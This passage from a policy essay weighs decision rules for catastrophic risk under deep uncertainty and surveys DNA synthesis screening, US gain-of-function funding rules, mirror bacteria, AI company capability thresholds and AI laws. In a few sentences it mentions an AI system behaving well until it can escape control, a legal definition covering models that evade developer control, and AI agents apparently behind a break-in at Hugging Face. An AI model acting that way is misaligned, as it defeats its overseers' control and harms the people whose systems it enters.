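Expected value also seems to make every choice depend on tiny probabilities of vast harm, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity survives for ten million years. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 500 lives on average, as many as the safeguard saves in a year at the higher estimate. Nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from no reduction at all. Someone with a far-fetched story about extinction could therefore claim priority over every hospital and vaccine programme, and someone else could claim priority over her by assuming more future people.

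One option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The threshold is hard to choose, and people could evade it by dividing a risk into small pieces. A 1% yearly risk spread evenly over 10,000 laboratories is about one in a million for each laboratory, so an official who ignored risks that small would ignore the whole danger unless she applied the threshold to the total.

Another reply is that far-fetched benefits may be offset by equally far-fetched harms. A project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction might have a similar chance of causing it, and without evidence that either is more likely, the two roughly cancel. But they may not cancel exactly, and with 500 trillion lives at stake, even a small imbalance would matter. A limit on how much any loss can count would solve that problem, but it would also treat deaths beyond the limit as almost irrelevant.

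None of these replies is fully satisfactory, but the case for the safeguard doesn't depend on them, because even the lower estimate is one in 20,000 a year and the 100,000 people who would die are alive today. The objection is much stronger against arguments that combine a tiny probability with trillions of future lives.

### Precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a weak and a strong version of the precautionary principle. Under the weak version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. An official who follows it still has to show that a measure is cost-effective, which depends on how likely the harm is. The strong version, the 1998 Wingspread statement, calls for precautions whenever an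 activity threatens health or the environment.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs of acting come now and the benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe.

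That last situation is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. One rule for it is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses an example by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A, you either get $100 or get shot. With option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks like the sensible choice.

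Gardiner recommends maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
- The person choosing cares little about the gains she gives up.
- The other options could end in a disaster that she can't accept.

He adds that the threat has to be realistic. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already made some judgement about its probability.

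Maximin has the odd implication that a strict follower would reject the safeguard, whichever estimate is right. An epidemic remains possible after the risk has halved, so the worst outcome with the safeguard is 100,000 deaths plus the $100 million it costs, while the worst outcome without it is 100,000 deaths. The follower would pay for a safeguard that made the epidemic impossible, but not for one that only made it less likely.

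A more useful kind of precaution is to plan for the highest credible probability. If that is 1%, the government should buy the safeguard without waiting to learn whether the true figure is lower. But the government must first decide which estimates are credible, which is difficult. If it treated every forecast as credible, the most pessimistic forecaster would determine its policy.

Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities exist, because people can't give a small probability too much weight unless there is one. He accepts that the objection can work when uncertainty is bounded, for example when people know that a probability lies between 0.02% and 0.05%. If officials trust the range from 0.005% to 1%, their uncertainty about the epidemic is bounded too.

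### When precaution forbids both choices

The influenza experiment might start a pandemic or help to prevent one, so a rule against any action that risks a catastrophe would forbid an official both to approve it and to refuse it.

AI poses a similar problem. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of wrongly signing or wrongly rejecting a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI. If governments wrongly refuse to sign, the result is human extinction. If they halt development needlessly, they give up medical, scientific and economic benefits, and may fall behind countries that don't sign or don't comply. Maximin would favour signing if the treaty ruled out extinction. But if a country that ignored the treaty might still build a dangerous system, extinction is possible whether or not governments sign,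 and maximin favours neither choice.

Gardiner's conditions avoid many of these conflicts because they apply only when people care little about what they give up. Sunstein objects that this can make the principle trivial. People should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe, but real precautions usually cost much more. He also argues that eliminating the worst case from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and safety.

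He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. If allowing a new technology could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, a follower of maximin would ban it, but a government that could easily absorb the loss should probably allow it. Officials can make this comparison without probabilities, but it helps little when both choices could end in catastrophe, as with the influenza experiment. They then have to ask which catastrophe is more likely.

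### Robust choice

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* recommends policies that do tolerably well across many plausible futures, even if they aren't the best for the most likely one. Deep uncertainty means that experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are or how to value them. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as accepting slightly worse expected performance in exchange for much better performance in the worst cases.

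One way to find a robust policy is to calculate each option's regret, which is the gap between how well it does and how well the best option would have done in the same future. Suppose the government could also buy a partial safeguard that costs $20 million a year and cuts the risk by a fifth.

| Option | Net benefit if the risk is 0.005% | Net benefit if the risk is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
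| No safeguard | $0 | $0 | $4.9 billion |
| Partial safeguard | –$10 million | $1.98 billion | $2.92 billion |
| Full safeguard | –$75 million | $4.9 billion | $75 million |

The full safeguard has the smallest maximum regret, so the government should buy it without settling which estimate is right. Robust choice is appealing because people who disagree about the probability by a factor of 200 can still agree on the policy.

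But they also have to agree on the range of futures and on what counts as doing tolerably well. If the highest risk they considered were 0.03%, the partial safeguard would have the smallest maximum regret. Even with the original range, it would also be the only acceptable option for a government that wanted to lose no more than $50 million if the risk was low and gain at least $1 billion if it was high. Someone who minimises regret also gives a barely possible future the same weight as a likely one.

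Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared decision rules based on expected value, precaution and robust choice. They used a computer model of a lake in which pollution brings economic benefits until it passes an unknown level and causes a change that may be irreversible. They tested three kinds of robust choice, which were giving up some of the best performance to depend less on assumptions, doing acceptably in many futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar policies. They found that robust choice may do better than expected value when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different policies to choose from. Robust choice therefore has little room to do better when the only options are buying one safeguard and doing nothing.

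### Fixed limits

Regulators in several industries set a maximum tolerable risk in advance, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

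A risk limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after learning how large it is. It can also make safety spending more consistent. But a limit is hard to apply if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, and it gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore think limits on AI risk should inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. They want companies to use these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to check. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to determine an acceptable risk from AI as an unsolved problem.

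Suppose the government sets a limit of 0.01% a year on the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At the lower estimate, the risk is already within the limit, so nobody has to buy the safeguard. At the higher estimate, the safeguard reduces the risk only to 0.5%, so the government has to do much more.

A limit on each person's risk would lead to a different result. In a world of eight billion, a 1% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths gives the average person about a one in eight million chance of dying from it each year. That is well below the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. But the regulators set their limits for people exposed to a nuclear plant, and applying them to the average person could make almost any epidemic of this size look tolerable.

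### When the safeguard is costly or dangerous

Expected value would favour the safeguard at both estimates if it cost $10 million a year, but not even at 1% if it cost $6 billion. The table compares the full safeguard with doing nothing.

| Rule | Costs $100 million, risk is 0.005% | Costs $100 million, risk is 1% | Costs $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Reject | Buy | Reject |
| Maximin | Reject | Reject | Reject |
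| Plan for the highest credible risk | Buy | Buy | Reject |
| Smallest maximum regret | Buy | Buy | Reject |
| Limit of 0.01% | Not required | Required, but not enough | Same as at $100 million |

Planning for the highest credible risk and minimising regret each give the same verdict at both estimates because each is applied to the whole range. The fixed limit is the only one of these rules that ignores cost. Regulators can allow for cost, but they then have to decide how much expense justifies leaving people in danger.

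Suppose the safeguard is a vaccine programme that requires work on live viruses, and that this work adds a 0.02% yearly chance of an equally deadly epidemic. If the original risk is 1%, the programme still saves 480 lives a year on average. If the original risk is 0.005%, the programme causes an average of 17.5 extra deaths a year, so it would be a bad choice even if it were free. It would also raise the total risk above the 0.01% limit.

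Someone minimising regret would still run the programme, because wrongly rejecting it could do far more harm than wrongly running it. But that depends on the 0.02% figure, and two estimates of the accident risk from influenza research differed by a factor of about 40 million. If the programme's own risk might be above 0.5%, someone planning for the highest credible risks would reject it.

### When to study the risk first

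A study is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. Suppose an official thinks estimates of 0.005% and 1% are equally likely to be right, and a perfect study could show which one is. On present evidence, she should buy the $100 million safeguard. The study has a 50% chance of saving her from wasting $75 million, so she should pay at most $37.5 million for it to guide one year's decision. If she waited a year for the result before buying the safeguard, she would give up an average of $2.4 billion. She should buy the safeguard now and fund the study at the same time.

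If the safeguard cost $4 billion, she should not buy it on present evidence, because its average benefit is only about $2.5 billion. But a study might show that the risk is 1%, in which case buying the safeguard would gain $1 billion, so the study is worth up to $500 million. Studying first makes sense because she would not have bought the safeguard this year anyway.

Real studies are less conclusive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and its results lowered the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a government that relied on the median, that would cut the safeguard's value from $1.5 billion to $1 billion. The government would buy the safeguard at $100 million either way. If the safeguard cost $1.2 billion, however, the trial would have changed the decision and been worth far more than it cost.

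Sunstein recounts that until 2023, White House guidance let American regulators consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay also has costs. He adds that regulators usually can't calculate those costs, because doing so requires the same information they are waiting for.

Waiting for clearer evidence is safest when harm builds up slowly and people can reverse it. It is much more dangerous when harm comes suddenly, because the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. A virus that spreads before it causes symptoms could reach many countries before anyone notices it. An AI system that behaved well until it could escape control would also give little warning.

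Irreversible harm is a reason to prepare before the evidence is complete. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent such harm later. For example, a government could keep vaccine factories ready without running them at full capacity. The option is useful only if a warning comes in time. Irreversibility also favours postponing some dangerous activities. A funder who refuses the influenza experiment this year can approve it next year, but nobody can recall an escaped virus. Delay can also do permanent harm if people die in a natural pandemic that the research would have helped to stop.

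### Speeding up protective technologies

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a machine that lets novices make viruses will arrive in ten years, and a vaccine against whole families of viruses will arrive in fifteen. Everyone would be exposed for five years. If extra funding brought the vaccine forward by three years, they would be exposed for only two.

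This helps whether the yearly risk during the gap is 0.005% or 1%. Officials need to know only which technology protects people, which endangers them, and that it is better for the protective one to come first. They still need a rough probability to decide how much to spend, since cutting exposure by three years avoids about a 3% chance of an epidemic at the higher figure and 0.015% at the lower one.

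The Future of Humanity Institute recommended several investments of this kind, including early detection of new pathogens and general-purpose vaccines, antivirals and antibiotics. Its brief explains that markets might develop these too slowly because protection against a global catastrophe benefits everyone, so a company or country that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. Public funding also burdens particular companies less than a ban would. Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to costly restrictions whose burdens fall unevenly, so they should find public funding easier to accept.

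Critics doubt that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. Supporters of the influenza experiment see it as protective while opponents see it as dangerous, so they disagree about where it belongs in the ordering. Protective research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. For example, methods that researchers developed partly to make language models follow people's intentions also helped turn those models into popular products, which attracted more investment in AI.

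Another criticism is that governments have little control over the order of inventions. A breakthrough in one field often depends on tools from another, and a country that slows a dangerous technology may get it from a rival anyway. This is a better argument against relying on delaying dangerous technologies than against funding protective ones. Governments already choose which research to pay for, and they can speed up a vaccine without slowing anything else. But they have to choose projects that would be hard to misuse. Monitoring sewage for new viruses is fairly safe, whereas making new viruses to test a vaccine would bring back the dispute over laboratory accidents.

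## Safeguards proposed and adopted for biotechnology and AI

Governments and AI companies have adopted several safeguards, although people still disagree about how likely extreme harm is. Each safeguard takes effect when someone judges that a DNA order, an experiment or an AI model may be dangerous. The rules for judging this are fairly exact for DNA orders, looser for experiments and loosest for AI models.

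### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that companies like his compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence looks dangerous, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make it.

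American suppliers did this voluntarily for years. The government issued its first guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and later tied screening to federal research funding. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules, and the White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, summarises the main requirements:

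- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
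- An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers against it. The government is phasing in the policy, which will take full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening to these purchases, but neither had passed by mid-November, according to NTI. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law in an open letter, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). US law doesn't apply to foreign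 suppliers unless they sell to Americans, though Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks many might adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a China Science Daily report, welcome the policy but point out other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do all the work.

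It is hard to tell how much screening reduces the risk because nobody can count the attacks it has prevented, but testers can place realistic orders for dangerous sequences and see how many suppliers notice. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

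If 80% of suppliers screen and each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who chooses a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught. An attacker who knows which suppliers do not screen has no chance of being caught, so the average is a poor measure of how well screening stops the attackers who matter most. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

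Screening also needs constant maintenance. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, researchers reported in October 2025 that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer tests, and screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared. Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that screening may become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if it did.

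The main objection from business is cost. Gammack writes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away a customer, who may then go to a less careful competitor. He concludes that screening should be compulsory for everyone. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes a similar case, arguing that suppliers unwilling to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. A compulsory requirement is a good answer to the complaint that careful companies lose business, but it doesn't make screening cheaper. Laboratories will presumably cover part of the cost through higher prices and wait longer for deliveries.

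### Ending federal funding for dangerous pathogen research

The US government has also restricted its funding of experiments like the one on influenza. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released on 28 July, bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research and states that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance".

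The definition has two parts, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving one of several outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects. It must also be capable of causing significant harm to society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, interprets it as covering Fouchier's experiments.

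The test therefore mostly concerns what an experiment might produce, whereas Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed largely about how well a laboratory could contain the virus. The government does not have to settle that argument, because it refuses to fund the most dangerous experiments however good the containment is.

Reviewers still have to decide which experiments count as dangerous. A project is "potential" dangerous research if relevant experts would expect it to produce one of the listed outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". An agency can fund such a project if an independent government-wide body confirms that it doesn't meet the stricter definition, which uses the word "substantial" instead. Mondaq calls the distinction critical, but nobody has put a number on either term. Two reviewers who agreed that a project had a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible could classify it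 differently.

The scientist who wants to do the work must first assess her own proposal and attest to the result in writing. Her institution must also assess all its life sciences research. If a project that has already passed federal review later seems to meet the definition, the researchers must stop immediately and notify the authorities within 24 hours. Agencies had up to 120 days to issue their own guidance, so the detailed rules were not due until November 2026.

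Earlier US policies relied mainly on lists of dangerous agents and types of experiment. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new policy as a move towards judging research by its possible consequences. A list is easy to apply but misses anything not on it. Participants in the Cambridge centre's 2017 horizon scan expected outdated lists of dangerous organisms to become a problem, but not for more than ten years.

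Judging research by its possible consequences can also discourage useful work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make it harder to know which studies the government will support. Researchers who aren't sure whether a project can legally be funded may choose a less interesting one. Defenders can reply that the review process leaves room for borderline work. The policy also doesn't ban purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a restricted list, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The loss of knowledge is probably small for the most extreme experiments, whose contribution to vaccines is disputed. It could be larger for ordinary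 work on how viruses resist drugs or evade immunity, since both are among the policy's listed outcomes.

The policy is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. But if 30 similar laboratories did this kind of work and ten of them stopped, expected infections would fall by a third, whichever estimate of the infection rate is right. That assumes the work doesn't move to a private funder or another country, where it might have worse oversight.

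### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror bacteria don't exist, so any judgement about their danger has to come from theory. Many molecules in living things can occur in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. For example, its proteins are made of "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout.

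In December 2024, 38 scientists set out their reasons for not making one. In outline, they argued that:

1. Immune systems recognise and destroy bacteria using molecules that fit the shapes of bacterial molecules, and mirror-image shapes might not fit.
2. The viruses and microbes that attack ordinary bacteria would have the same difficulty, so mirror bacteria would have few natural enemies.
3. Some nutrients are the same in both forms, so mirror bacteria could find food in the environment and in the body.
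4. They might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread in a way that nobody could reverse.

The scientists thought making such an organism was probably at least a decade away. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, says they called for a moratorium on creating one.

Unlike the physicists' calculation about igniting the atmosphere, the argument about mirror bacteria depends on how several biological systems would respond to something they have never encountered. The argument's third step may be the weakest, because a bacterium that could not use most ordinary food might grow too slowly to cause disease. Scientists can test parts of the argument safely without making a living mirror organism, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins.

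The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that some researchers doubt it is sensible to raise the alarm before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or documented a threat from it. This criticism would be stronger if waiting were safe, but the clearest way to document the threat would be to build the organism, which the moratorium is meant to prevent. A moratorium would also cause the least disruption now, while few people have spent money or careers on the work. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who issued the warning, had been trying to make a mirror cell.

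A better reason for caution about the moratorium is that it could come to cover useful research. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make them without a mirror organism, and the 2024 warning was not aimed at them. But each improvement in making large mirror molecules also makes a mirror cell easier to build, so funders will have to decide at what point to stop supporting this work.

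The scientists' call is not binding by itself, but Wain-Hobson reports that a footnote in the July 2026 policy classifies creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which would make it ineligible for US federal funding. Very little has been lost to these precautions so far, even if the scientists turn out to be wrong.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Oversight of biological research also provided a model for AI. Jackson and colleagues describe the older US rules on research that could be misused as the most technically mature attempt to use thresholds to govern dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers committed to assessing the risks of their most advanced systems, and companies have since published frameworks with their own thresholds. Under these frameworks, a company tests a new model, decides whether it has reached a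 threshold and, if so, applies the safeguards it promised for that level.

OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In July 2025, OpenAI applied this rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice this much help, but was applying the rating as a precaution. It added safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring conversations about biology.

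This puts the burden on the company to show that its model is safe. When evidence is poor, a company that acts only if it can show that a threshold has been crossed will release the model with fewer safeguards than one that acts whenever it cannot rule this out. The Active Site trial, which began in the same summer, shows how much this difference can matter, because its inconclusive results proved neither danger nor safety.

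If companies acted on every danger they could not rule out, they would restrict almost every new model for dangers nobody had studied. The rule seems reasonable for OpenAI's decision because the precautions were fairly mild. The system would refuse some biologists' legitimate questions, but everyone could still use it for other work.

Anthropic has two thresholds for AI help with chemical and biological weapons. The first covers helping people with basic scientific training make known kinds of weapon, and the second covers helping to make novel weapons that could do far more damage. In September 2026, Anthropic found that only the first had been reached. Having two thresholds lets it increase safeguards in stages. But the finding on the second threshold is much harder to check, because no laboratory can safely test whether an AI model would help a skilled team create a new kind of pandemic.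 Anthropic has to infer this from safer tasks and the opinions of specialists.

Nobody has measured how much harm these safeguards prevent. They also last only as long as the company keeps its promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. That could well be true, but the promise no longer applies in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to take risks.

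Critics also object that developers assess themselves. The same company writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, interprets the results and earns money if it releases the model. One reply is that outsiders know the systems less well and often lack the access to test them properly. This is a reason to involve developers, but hardly to rely on them alone, especially after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely cause. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance before allowing a release.

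### What the AI laws require

Several governments now require developers to assess catastrophic risks, but none has settled how they should do it. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Under the code, signatories should model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that researchers don't agree on what they are.

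California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident involving an AI model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers certain causes of such an incident, including a model that helps with biological weapons or evades its developer's control. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

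The definition specifies the harm exactly but gives no probability, referring only to a "foreseeable and material risk". Fifty deaths is also far below the lowest threshold that most researchers use for a global catastrophe, which is 10 million deaths. A developer could comply by concentrating on incidents that would kill a few hundred people, for which there is better evidence, and say little about extinction.

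New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has added a law on audits. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it described and reported the results honestly, but they will have more trouble judging whether those were the right tests. A company can pass an audit by correctly running the capability test its framework calls for, even if that test misses the main danger.

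The different totals from Bates's survey showed that the choice of method matters a great deal. If a law does not specify the method, a developer with similar data could publish the lowest figure without saying anything false.

Legislators can fairly say that they had no agreed method to prescribe. If they had written one into law in 2025, companies might now have to use a method that researchers had abandoned. Jackson and colleagues propose combining risk modelling with independent evaluation, more disclosure and institutions that keep the models up to date. A law could also require developers to publish their assumptions and show how the result changes under other reasonable ones. This would leave developers free to choose their model but make self-serving choices much easier to spot.

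### The Cambridge centre's recommendations

The Cambridge centre's advice to the House of Lords was less about particular technologies. Avin and colleagues recommended three kinds of measure that bear on these safeguards:

- Foresight: regular, transparent and formal horizon scanning, both within each area of risk and across them.
- Accountability: investment in regulation, auditing and academic research, so that people outside the companies can hold developers to account.
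- Resilience: stronger systems for food, power and sharing information, because many different disasters could damage them.

They also wanted Britain to seek international limits on military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons, and wanted officials to assess risks at the earliest stages of developing or buying new technology.

Governments have adopted measures that resemble some of this advice, though not necessarily because of it. They have made the most progress on accountability. California, New York and the European Union now place legal duties on AI developers. Britain set up a public institute in 2023 that tests advanced AI models, but the country still had no law specifically for such models when the government described its plans in September 2026.

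Foresight has advanced in places. The British government compares dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks in its National Risk Register, which plots the likelihood of each against its impact, according to Touzet and colleagues. Such a register already existed when the centre gave its evidence, but the centre was concerned about whether the government's process could handle unprecedented catastrophes. In the United States, the July 2026 policy creates a group of officials from several agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology, according to Nextgov. This is close to the standing foresight the centre had in mind, but it covers only one combination of risks, and the centre most wanted scanning across all of them.

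The centre had also proposed a parliamentary group on future generations and a duty on government to consider the long-term effects of its policies. Members of Parliament formed the group, which had no formal powers. A private member's bill to create such a duty for the United Kingdom did not become law.

The DNA rules, research bans and AI laws are all meant to prevent a catastrophe, and none of them would keep food or electricity available if one happened. Gronvall makes a similar point in 王's report. She thinks screening synthetic DNA is necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help in both natural and laboratory-made pandemics.
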